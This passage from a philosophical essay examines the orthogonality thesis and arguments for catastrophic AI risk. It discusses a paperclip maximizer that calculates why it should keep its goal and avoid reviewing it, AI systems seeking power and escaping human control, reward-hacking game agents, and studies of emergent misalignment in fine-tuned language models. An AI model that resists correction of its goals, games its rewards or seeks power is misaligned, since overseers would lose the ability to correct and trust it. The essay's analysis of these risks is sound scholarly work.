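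Historical examples support both sides. In a summary of his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung grants that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. On the other side, Stuart Armstrong begins *General purpose intelligence* with scientists whose morals varied widely. He counts Darwin as humanitarian, Newton as vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral, and he names a few, including the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who did real evil.

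Neither list is a fair sample, and everyone on both was human. Darwin had family and friends before he developed his theory, so his kindness may owe little to his intelligence. At most, Aaronson's observation suggests that intelligence helps people who already care about others to recognize a bad cause.

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more specific proposal, which Dung discusses in the paper. Railton suggests that agents develop the capacities to respond to evidence and to moral features of a situation together, and that each depends on the other. He supports this partly with evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove the moral capacity from a general AI without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, but Frank doesn't need that claim, because he is only forecasting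 what is likely.

### Minds that get values along with knowledge

Heylighen bases a similar forecast on biology. To survive and reproduce, animals must detect dangers such as poison before those dangers kill them. Evolution has therefore given them internal substitutes for natural selection, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald T. Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste has provided both a prediction that the berry will cause illness and a valuation of the berry as bad. Eyesight also combines prediction and valuation, since it picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest of the scene. Heylighen concludes that the two are inseparable in practice.

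Even if intelligence always comes with values, they need not be good ones. A cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest is acting on values that evolution supplied. Suppose engineers bred machines for thousands of generations, each time keeping the ones that made the most paperclips. The survivors might well have many vicarious selectors, such as an aversion to damp warehouses and an interest in wire. These overlapping values would let them ignore most irrelevant options, as Heylighen thinks a capable agent must. Heylighen could object that these machines would care about wire and dry warehouses for their own sake and so would not be pure paperclip maximizers. That may be true, but they could still be dangerous to everyone else.

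Language models get their values differently, by learning from human writing. Heylighen asks how a model would complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is". Hardly anyone writes that it is fine, so the model will almost never produce that ending. If this also holds for longer plans, engineers who train systems on human text will tend to get systems with roughly human values, whether or not they try to.

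This is a reason to think that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer by accident, but not that an existing one would give up its goal. Heylighen holds that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from users' prompts, so on his view they would have no worthless final goal to give up.

### Learning the truth and acting on it

Even if there are facts about which goals are worthless, the argument from general reasoning still has to meet Häggström's other two conditions. The machine has to learn the facts, and learning them has to change what it pursues.

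On most subjects, a machine's mistakes make its predictions or plans fail. If it overestimates the strength of steel, for example, its factory roof may collapse. But if it is wrong about the worth of paperclips, its predictions still come true and its plans still succeed. So whatever process made it an excellent planner would correct its errors about steel but not its error about the worth of paperclips.

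Frank can point out that facts about infinite sets don't hold up roofs either, and mathematicians discover those by thinking. But mathematicians start from axioms they find compelling, and someone who started from different axioms could reason faultlessly to different theorems. If moral thinking is like this, a thinker has to start near the truth to reach it. A machine that learned from human writing might start near enough, but one that started with only a liking for paperclips might think for a million years and arrive at a consistent philosophy in which only paperclips matter.

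Bostrom describes two ways a machine could keep its goal even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people without a desire. The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation from such beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, so a theory of how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it.

Dung grants that a superintelligence might answer the question "What ought I to do?" better than anyone alive and write excellent papers on ethics. But he argues that if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would still have no motive to follow its own advice.

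Some philosophers think nobody could be in this position. Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, or at least has a reason to. Externalists deny this. Frank needs internalism about motivation as well as moral realism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, 41.18% internalism and 44.80% externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximizer may be neither.

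Dung argues that even strong internalism would not help. Internalists know that some people speak and write expertly about right and wrong but feel no pull to act accordingly. They say that such people are not sincerely judging that they ought to do anything, and perhaps use "wrong" only to mean "what others call wrong". If a machine said that killing was wrong and carried on killing, a strong internalist would conclude that it was not sincerely judging killing to be wrong, rather than that it was going to stop.

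If strong internalism is true, therefore, any moral judgement the machine makes will move it, but such judgements are harder to make. High intelligence-1 is not enough, because the expert who feels no pull does not lack intelligence. If externalism is true, the machine may learn the moral facts easily and disregard them just as easily. On either view, Frank needs something besides better reasoning.

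Müller and Cannon also ask whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation would endanger anyone. But a machine that lacks moral motivation can still be strongly motivated to do other things, as the paperclip maximizer is to make paperclips.

### The choice as the machine would make it

Besides pointing out gaps in Frank's argument, defenders have a positive reason to expect the machine to keep its goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to it. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He thinks it may be more fundamental than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular body but a strong reason to care what its copies will pursue.

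When Häggström's paperclip maximizer was prompted to consider preserving ecosystems, it judged the proposal by how many paperclips it would yield. Suppose it makes a trillion paperclips a year and expects to run for a hundred years. If it switched to preserving ecosystems, it would close its mines and factories after one more year. It works out what would happen in each case.

| Choice | Paperclips made | Forest saved |
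|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of making paperclips | 100 trillion | None |
| Adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems | 1 trillion | 500 million hectares |

The machine can fill in the last column as accurately as any ecologist. But paperclips are still its only final goal when it chooses, so it gives the forest no weight and keeps its goal, because 100 trillion paperclips is more than 1 trillion. If it had switched, it would have been glad about the forest, but it does not yet care about forests when it makes the choice.

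The machine may also avoid reconsidering its goal, for the same reason. Suppose a thorough review of its goals would have a 10% chance of persuading it to switch. Its expected output would drop to 90.1 trillion paperclips, which is 90% of 100 trillion plus 10% of 1 trillion. The review would be worth the risk only if it also made the machine more efficient, raising its expected output to more than 111 trillion if it kept its goal.

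People reason like this too, if the change is stark enough. A father offered a pill that would make him indifferent to his children and blissfully devoted to collecting stamps will refuse it, even if he believes it would make him happier. A torturer who refused a pill that would make him kind would be reasoning in the same way. The goal-preservation argument implies that an agent will protect its goals, good or bad, but not that it would be right to, so Mira can accept it.

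Bostrom lists some exceptions. If other agents can inspect its goals, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might also change its goals if others reward or punish it for having certain ones. To save storage space, it might drop part of a complicated goal, such as a rule for valuing platinum paperclips when it will probably never find any platinum. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, as a person might want to become compassionate.

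In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its code. It orders the machine to change its goal, threatening to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and offering to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if it obeys. That is a thousand times as many as the machine in the table could make in its hundred years. Häggström's machine rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. He notes that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory of rational choice that is partly meant to protect agents from blackmail.

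This machine gives up its worthless goal, but not because the goal is worthless. It would have accepted the same offer from a captor that cared only about staples. Of Bostrom's exceptions, only a final goal about its own goals could lead an agent to adopt a new goal because it was better, and someone must already have given the agent that wish to improve.

The goal-preservation argument also assumes that the agent has a definite final goal and decides for itself whether to change it. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. This is compatible with the paperclip argument. The theory does not rule out changes that happen to an agent, but under it an agent should refuse a change that it can foresee and avoid, if the change would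 be worse by its present values.

People seem to change most of their goals without deciding to. Few people decide to lose interest in football, for example. Current AI systems do not choose most changes to their goals either, because engineers make those changes by retraining the systems.

### Four possibilities for an agent that can reflect

Müller and Cannon ask what could stop a generally superintelligent agent from reflecting on its goals and improving them. They list four replies a defender of the orthogonality thesis might give, and reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. Häggström answers each of the four points separately.

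| What the defender might say | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot reflect on its goals. | No. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence. |
| It can, but it would not. | It would sometimes, though nobody knows how often. |
| It would reflect, but never revise its goals. | Mostly right. It would rarely or never revise its final goals, except in special cases such as the captor's offer. |
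| It would revise its goals, but not act on the new ones. | No. A machine's goals are whatever it acts towards. |

He rejects the first possibility because a superintelligence, by definition, far outdoes people in virtually every field of interest, including thinking about goals. But defining superintelligence this way does not give any machine that ability. A machine with very high intelligence-1 that could not examine its final goals would not count as superintelligent, though it might still easily outperform everyone.

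His reason for rejecting the last possibility also depends partly on how he uses the word "goal". An ordinary speaker would say that a smoker who resolves to quit but keeps smoking has a new goal and is failing to act on it, while Häggström would say that the smoker's goal has not changed. The forecast is the same under either description, because a machine that privately concluded that forests mattered more but kept making paperclips would do the forests just as much harm.

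Häggström treats the second possibility as an open question. A superintelligent machine would constantly review its instrumental goals to find better ways of reaching its final one, but it is less clear whether it would review the final goal. People seem to benefit from occasionally stepping back to look at their lives, and they do it more than other animals. Häggström admits that applying this to machines would be a wild extrapolation, and he thinks the answer may depend on how engineers design the machine.

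Häggström disagrees with Müller and Cannon mainly about whether reflection would lead an agent to revise its goals. Müller and Cannon think that a person brought up to care only about counting sand or making paperclips could reflect on this and change. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try one thing after another until something feels right. He thinks the people who come closest to being as steady as a paperclip maximizer are those like the drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

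Dung also replies that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people do not revise. A hunger striker is not a clear counterexample, since she still feels hunger but puts her cause ahead of it. But if only such drives count as final goals, then a scholar's love of truth and a parent's love for a child do not count. The comparison with machines then covers very little of what people mean when they say someone has changed their goals.

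Bostrom discusses a harder case, in which someone who does not especially like children decides to have one, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. This looks like a deliberate change of final goals. Bostrom suggests that the person may already have wanted to become someone who cares in this way, or may have wanted to be a parent, which requires the change. That may be right, but a theorist could find a similar explanation for any change of goal.

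### Did it ever have the goal?

Häggström replied to Lindenfors that a machine that switched to a worthier goal had never really had the paperclip goal. This is an explanation of the same sort. It conflates two meanings of "final goal", which the subscript test can separate. A final goal-1 is what an agent now pursues for its own sake. A final goal-2 is what it would keep pursuing for its own sake however much it learned and reflected.

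The machine that switched had paperclips as its final goal-1 and then lost that goal, but paperclips were never its final goal-2. A defender can make the orthogonality thesis look safe by moving between the two meanings. He uses final goal-1 to describe the paperclip maximizer, since it is easy to describe a clever machine that is currently pursuing paperclips, and final goal-2 when somebody suggests that the machine would give up that goal.

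He loses this protection if he has to use final goal-2 throughout. The thesis then implies that some very capable agent would keep pursuing paperclips however much it learned and reflected, which Frank doubts. If every very capable agent would eventually turn to the same worthy goal, then that goal is the final goal-2 of them all, and the thesis is false.

Häggström has a principled reason for treating his two stories differently. He accepts that the captured machine had the paperclip goal and gave it up, because it did so for the sake of paperclips. The other machine switched because ecosystems were worthier, which a desire for paperclips could not explain. In effect, he holds that an agent has a final goal only if that goal explains everything the agent does, including any decision to abandon it. This definition is reasonable for a theory of ideal agents, but it cannot show that a real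 machine, which may have several motives or none, would behave like an ideal one.

The parties can avoid the phrase "final goal" by treating a machine's goals over time as a path and asking where the path ends, a suggestion Häggström credits to Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path could end at nearly any goal. If morality exists and any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn it and obey it, every path would end at the same goal. There might also be only a few possible endings, in which case engineers would have to start a machine on a path that led to a good one. Or some paths might never end, and the machine would keep changing its goals for as long as it ran.

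### Could every path end in the same place?

Armstrong thinks the idea that very capable agents would all end up with the same goals owes much of its appeal to wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings of human design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms of human design would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison is fair up to a point, but "superefficient algorithm" is no more neutral than "rational being", because it makes people think of something like a sorting program, which nobody expects to reconsider its task.

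His other arguments do not depend on the wording. People who build a powerful machine want it to do what they want, and they would try to stop its goals from drifting. If their own aims were immoral, they would try to make a machine that did not care about morality. For all such machines to end up with the same goals, all these builders would have to fail, including those who foresaw this drift and tried everything they could think of to prevent it.

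Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the likely results of different actions. Someone could connect it to a less capable machine whose goal was to make paperclips. If that machine asked the Oracle which of its options would yield the most paperclips and then carried out the answer, the pair would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Frank could reply that an Oracle clever enough to be useful would refuse to help, but he would then have to explain how getting better at answering questions could by itself give a machine scruples.

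These arguments are strong against the view that no capable machine could keep a bad goal. They are weaker against a modest forecast about the machines people will actually build, since most builders are not trying to make something immoral. Armstrong asks why machines that don't get the goals their builders intended should end up with roughly moral goals, when they could as easily end up with any others. Heylighen has an answer for machines that learn from human writing, which is that the writing would move them towards ordinary human values. But Frank predicted that intelligence would have this effect, and here it would come from the writing.

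Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. It might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each of these either insufficient or unlikely to happen in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers arrange for it.

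A machine that merely finds kindness useful can be hard to tell from one that values people. Bostrom describes a machine that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as that yields more digits than destroying people would. Until its situation changed, it would behave exactly as Frank hopes a reformed machine would. So Frank's forecast can be hard to test by watching machines.

### Evidence from trained systems

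Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which engineers write a rule for awarding points, called a reward function, and train a system to earn as many as possible. Engineers can train a system to do well on nearly any reward function if the rewards are not too rare. Some systems that play video games have found ways to collect points without playing the game as its designers meant, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Becoming very good at these pointless behaviors did not lead the systems to stop.

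However, these systems had narrow abilities and may have been unable to evaluate whether going in circles was worthwhile. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to solve a wide range of real problems with any reward function they chose. It is also unclear how far the lesson extends to systems that get most of their ability in other ways, such as by learning to predict text.

Experiments on language models come closer to Frank's question, because these models have learned a great deal of human moral thought. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) took models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the narrow task of writing computer code with security flaws. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), OpenAI's original GPT-4o rarely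 produced insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier report by Betley, Tan and colleagues, described three comparison groups. One learned to write secure code. Another learned to write the same insecure code, but in conversations that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a class on computer security. The third consisted of jailbroken models, which comply with harmful requests. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds for the insecure-code models and six for each comparison group. None of the comparison groups showed the broad change, and Betley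 and colleagues write in their abstract that giving the insecure code a benign motive prevented the misalignment.

Later researchers have confirmed the effect but disagree about its cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes the weights only minimally. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

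*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests the hypothesis that narrow training wears away the good behaviour that developers added earlier. It compares three versions of one coding model: the base version, one trained to follow instructions, and one fine-tuned on insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a different explanation. Models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on a shared internal representation of general misbehaviour, and it may be easier to train a model to misbehave in general than in just one way.

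If the shared-representation account is right, it gives some support to Heylighen's view that skills and values do not separate neatly. The engineers set out to change how a model wrote code, and its opinions about slavery changed too. The benign-motive group matters because the code was the same and only the apparent purpose differed. But if developers add good behaviour and a little further training can wear it away, skills and values look more separate, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest.

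Neither explanation helps Frank much. GPT-4o's ability to discuss ethics did not keep it from ending up with worse values, and these results show no sign that the model recognised its new behaviour as bad and dropped it. But a defender would want a different test, because the change came from outside and the model never had to choose between keeping its old goals and adopting new ones.

Railton's proposal suggests a useful experiment with these models. If moral and other abilities depend on each other, a model that becomes broadly misaligned should also lose some general ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticizes earlier safety tests for not separating misalignment from loss of capability. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour alongside capability, and compares each fine-tuned model with a matched benign control. A model that behaved much worse but lost no other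 ability would be evidence against Railton's proposal.

Frank would prefer evidence that more capable models have better goals. Heylighen reports that language models seem to become better at moral reasoning as they become better at reasoning in general. He also reports that recent chatbots handle dilemmas at the highest of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, where people reason from universal principles. We would expect this if Dung is right that a superintelligence could excel at ethics. But Dung's point was that answering moral questions well does not show what an agent cares about. Developers also work on a model's behaviour and its abilities at the same time, so the two could both improve even if neither affects the other.

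It is not clear that these models have final goals. Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is probably one of its goals. By that test, a model that gives misaligned answers to one question in five does not seem to have either a fixed malicious goal or a fixed benevolent one. Consistent good behaviour would be ambiguous too, since a machine like Bostrom's pi calculator would also behave well for as long as that served its goal.

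A better test of Frank's forecast would use several systems that differ in general ability but have all learned to pursue the same pointless goal. The experimenters would give the systems time to reflect and the power to change their own goals. The training material would have to contain no criticism of the pointless goal, because a system trained on such criticism might simply repeat it. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counted as having the goal. If the more capable systems gave up the goal more often and took up something worthwhile instead, Frank's forecast would have real support.

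## Does the definition change the argument for catastrophic risk?

If Frank's forecast is wrong, a machine could become extremely capable and still pursue a worthless goal. The usual argument that such a machine would be very dangerous uses the idea of intelligence twice, and Müller and Cannon think the word changes meaning between the two uses. If they are right, the definition of "intelligence" matters far more than most disputes over words.

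### One argument, two senses

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument like this:

- Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: an agent could have any goal, however intelligent it was.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI, which here means a risk of extinction.

The singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake people in intelligence. In a classic 1965 statement of the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. The argument for catastrophic risk also needs the orthogonality thesis, because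 people could safely lose control of a machine that was bound to be kind.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if one reads them charitably, but that a charitable reader has to take "intelligence" in a different sense each time. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. That is general intelligence, the kind people have, and a great deal more of it. When he states the orthogonality thesis, he means skill at finding means to a given end. With "g" for general and "i" for instrumental, the argument becomes:

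- Superintelligent-g AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence-i can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI, in both senses at once, poses an existential risk.

This argument is invalid, meaning its premises could be true and its conclusion false. It has the same fault as "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark."

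A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of the part is true of the whole. Müller and Cannon anticipate this and reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. They are right that it need not hold for the whole. A car with an engine of any size can be noisy, but it does not follow that it can still be noisy with a good silencer. If general intelligence includes something that suppresses bad goals as a silencer suppresses noise, a generally intelligent agent may not be able to have every goal that is compatible with instrumental intelligence.

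The argument could avoid this problem by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon argue that neither sense works. They doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence, because they expect a generally intelligent agent to reflect on its goals and revise them. This expectation is close to Frank's forecast and has the same difficulties. They doubt the singularity claim if both premises are about instrumental intelligence, because they do not see how an agent that could only find means to a given end would get out of human control.

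### Why AlphaZero is harmless

Their best evidence for this doubt is that some programs already surpass humans at finding means to a goal, and they threaten nobody. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play board games, are far better than any human at choosing moves that lead to a win. A chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including what chess pieces look like, so it will not try to win by bribing its opponent or protecting its power supply.

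The obvious explanation is that these programs are good at only one thing. Bostrom's definition of intelligence concerns planning and means-ends reasoning "in general". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition Müller and Cannon also quote, require an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". By either standard, AlphaZero is not very intelligent. Müller and Cannon consider this explanation and ask what would have to change for such a program to start considering other environments. It would need to look beyond the chessboard and work out what else mattered. They regard that ability as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why an agent that had it would not also question its goal.

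Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, which is by definition the ability to achieve goals. A paperclip maximizer with enough of this ability could turn the world into paperclips.

Using "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence in both premises answers the charge of ambiguity, but it settles less about the singularity claim than it seems to. An agent that can achieve its goals in nearly every environment can also achieve them in one full of people who want to switch it off, so it is more or less true by definition that people could not control it. The definition does not show that anyone is likely to build such an agent.

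Müller defended the paper in a discussion on LessWrong, where he posts as VCM. He suggested that purely instrumental intelligence would be "very limited". He wrote that generality comes in degrees, and that a machine would need a fairly high degree of it to threaten humanity's existence, high enough to exclude orthogonality. He conceded that he and Cannon had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined", as something like what I would do if I had the machine's utility function. He doubted that this "me in the machine" picture describes what any real machine would do, and thought that people who rely on it should give a fuller account. He also said that he and Cannon were not trying to show that AI is safe, but had looked for a sound version of the best-known argument and had not found one.

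Häggström could accept that generality comes in degrees and still say that Müller has put two abilities on one scale. An agent can become able to handle more subjects, and it can become more willing to revise its final goals, but these need not increase together. A good barrister will learn about shipping or sheep disease if a case requires it, but will not ask in court whether her client deserves to win. She can ask that outside court, which is Müller and Cannon's point about people, but her ability to learn new subjects does not seem to depend on her doing so.

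A remark by Müller in the same discussion suggests why he thinks otherwise. The paper lists thoughts that a Go-playing machine supposedly could not have, and someone had questioned one of them, the thought that maximal overall utility is better than minimal. Müller explained that he meant pleasure and pain, and that one need only agree that the idea is worth considering. He added, "on our interpretation the orthogonality thesis says that one cannot consider this". That is a much stronger thesis than Bostrom's, which concerns the goals an agent can have, not the thoughts it can have. Bostrom's thesis allows a paperclip maximizer to consider the claim that pleasure is better than pain and still go on pursuing paperclips. Wide-ranging thought is therefore incompatible with the thesis as Müller and Cannon read it, but it conflicts with Bostrom's version only if considering such ideas would change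 what the agent pursues.

### Suppose "intelligence" means intelligence-1

Häggström needs "intelligence" to mean intelligence-1. With this definition, the orthogonality thesis is easy to accept as a claim about what is possible, and even Müller and Cannon accept it. The singularity claim is now the harder one to defend, because its defender has to show that people might really build something with enough intelligence-1 to escape their control.

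In 2021, Müller and Cannon could reasonably ask how a program might get beyond its chessboard. Language models now provide part of the answer. Heylighen observes that people can hold long conversations with one program about practically any topic. The programs acquired this range by learning from an enormous amount of text, without first being taught to question their goals. They can also discuss ethics, but Heylighen thinks they have no goals of their own, so he is unlikely to overstate how far they have reflected on their goals.

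A system with a wide range might still be unable to outwit governments, and Heylighen doubts that more computing power would give it that ability. He grants that extra computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. But he thinks more reasoning about societies, markets and the weather soon brings diminishing returns, because reliable information runs out. No system, however clever, could work out from crime statistics who would commit which crime and when.

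Heylighen is probably right about crime, but a machine trying to escape control would not need such good predictions. It would only need to do better than the people trying to stop it, who are also short of information. His better point is that new knowledge of the world comes from interacting with it, through experiments, instruments and other people, and that no independent AI system could do all that by itself. A machine with access only to a library could learn only so much. But how much an actual system could interact with the world depends on what its owners connect it to, and companies do not usually pay for a capable system and then leave it disconnected.

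The singularity claim is also easier to defend in a weaker form. Müller and Cannon wrote that a superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. Replying to a reader on LessWrong, Müller agreed that they had meant it would definitely be out of control, but added that the argument perhaps does not require this and would take a different form without it. Someone who says only that the machine *could* get out of control has less to prove, but can conclude only that a catastrophe could happen.

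### Suppose it means intelligence-2

If "intelligence" means intelligence-2, the orthogonality thesis is false by definition, because an agent with very high intelligence-2 would drop a worthless goal. The argument for catastrophe then loses a premise, and the objection seems to succeed.

But she has also changed the singularity claim. "Superintelligence" now refers to a machine that is much better than people at judging goals as well as at reaching them, and she needs some reason to think that anyone is about to build one. The usual reason is that AI systems keep getting better at the tasks people test them on. Whether that supports the new claim depends on what the tests measure.

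Heylighen cites early results from Kirgis and colleagues (2026), which indicate that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Unlike problems with known answers, open-ended research requires an agent to decide for itself which experiments are worth running. These experiments are instrumental goals, steps towards answering the question, so the results don't show how well an agent can judge its final goal. An agent that decided the question wasn't worth answering and worked on malaria instead would do badly.

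So such a test measures intelligence-1, as does almost any test that sets a task and marks the result. The agents' poor results suggest that they did not yet have very high intelligence-1 for open-ended research. If later agents did as well as people, that would be good evidence of progress in intelligence-1 but almost no evidence about intelligence-2, since a system that never questions an assignment can get full marks.

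An objector who uses "intelligence" to mean intelligence-2 therefore cannot take rising scores as a sign that superintelligence is coming. She can say that superintelligence is distant and would be harmless if it came, but the scores would still be rising. If engineers built a machine that could outplan every government on Earth and cared only about paperclips, she would have to say that it was not a superintelligence, and people would still have to decide what to do about the danger it posed.

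Müller and Cannon conclude that the real issue is highly capable instrumental AI, which could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They allow that this may be a catastrophic risk, a term that covers extinction as well as very large and lasting damage short of it. They add that such AI would not be general superintelligence or the result of a singularity. How reassuring this is depends on whether Müller was right that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited. If he was, the danger resembles that of other powerful technologies, but if he was not, it is the same danger that the paperclip maximizer poses.

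Intelligence-2 does not guarantee safety either. Häggström discusses what might happen if there were a true morality and a superintelligent machine obeyed it. He cites Bostrom, who considered the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested that people who still had a choice could compromise by keeping the Milky Way and handing over nearly everything else.

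Most readers will take the example as a reason to doubt hedonistic utilitarianism. But anyone who trusts a machine to find out which goals are worth pursuing has to be ready for an unwelcome answer. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they do not advocate it. They suggest that it would then be odd to keep calling extinction a "risk", though the people facing it might disagree.

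### The argument without the word

Since neither definition removes the danger, it should be possible to state the argument without the word "intelligence". One version goes like this:

1. People may well build AI agents that far outdo any human at predicting, planning and finding means, across a wide range of subjects that includes human behaviour.
2. Becoming this capable does not guarantee that an agent will have final goals that people can live with.
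3. Engineers may fail to give an agent such goals, and may not find out until they have put it to work.
4. An agent with other goals would probably seek power, because power is useful for achieving most goals.
5. People might be unable to stop it, and its success would be a catastrophe for them.
6. So building these agents carries a risk of catastrophe.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* sets out much the same premises. The only part of the orthogonality thesis it keeps is the claim that capability does not guarantee good goals. Nell, who won't call the paperclip maximizer intelligent, can accept every premise. Frank will mainly object that very capable agents would correct their own goals, or that single-minded agents would never become so capable.

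Others reject the argument for reasons that neither Frank nor Nell has raised. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are useful for nearly any final goal, but he doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. David Thorstad argues that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not support much worry about catastrophe. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a modest version of the claim against them. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he also finds that it often yields no prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, it is hard to say whether a shipping line or a newspaper would give its owner more power without knowing the owner's goals. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance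 of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people have most reason to fear.

A similar debate concerns AI systems that the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call "extremely powerful". They challenge the hope that humanity will survive by aligning such systems, that is, by getting them to want what people want. They argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, that these systems will probably seek power and self-preservation, and that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they have not substantiated the claim that such systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. A definition of "intelligence" would not help either side, because they disagree about what the systems would want and what people could do about it.

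### From "possible" to "likely"

Stating the argument without the word "intelligent" also makes it easier to examine the common complaint that people who warn about AI prove a bad outcome is possible and then talk as though it were likely. The orthogonality thesis gives no probability for any combination of capability and goals.

Even Müller and Cannon, in their reconstruction, don't distinguish two senses of "may". They say that a superintelligent AI "may have more or less any goal" and that nobody could control it, and they infer a risk of conflict between its goals and people's. This follows if "may" means that we don't know which goal the AI will have, just as I should open a parcel carefully if, for all I know, it contains a snake. But if "may" means only that a superintelligent AI could have any goal, nothing follows about the risk, just as knowing that a parcel is large enough to hold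 a snake doesn't tell me how likely it is to contain one.

A bolder version of the inference is that a superintelligent machine will almost certainly have a fatal goal, because only a tiny fraction of possible final goals would allow humans to survive. This would be a good argument if engineers picked goals at random, but they don't. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of the possible strings of characters that would fit on a page make sense, yet most of the mail people receive does make sense, because other people wrote it.

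Tarsney does assign an agent's final goals at random, but for a different purpose, which is to find out whether the agent would be more likely than not to pursue power. The random draw represents complete ignorance about what the agent wants, so it treats all outcomes alike beforehand and rules out no set of preferences. This is a sensible way to find out what follows from capability alone, but it doesn't describe how engineers produce AI systems, and someone who knows how a particular system learned its behaviour is no longer completely ignorant of what it wants.

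The environment matters as well. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes a strong reading of the thesis, on which nearly any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each pair is compatible in at least one environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong reading. In Häggström's story, for instance, a more powerful machine makes it worthwhile for a captured paperclip maximizer to give up its goal. The weak reading survives such cases, but it gives no reason to expect a particular pair in a particular environment, just as the fact that penguins can live somewhere gives no reason to expect one in the Sahara.

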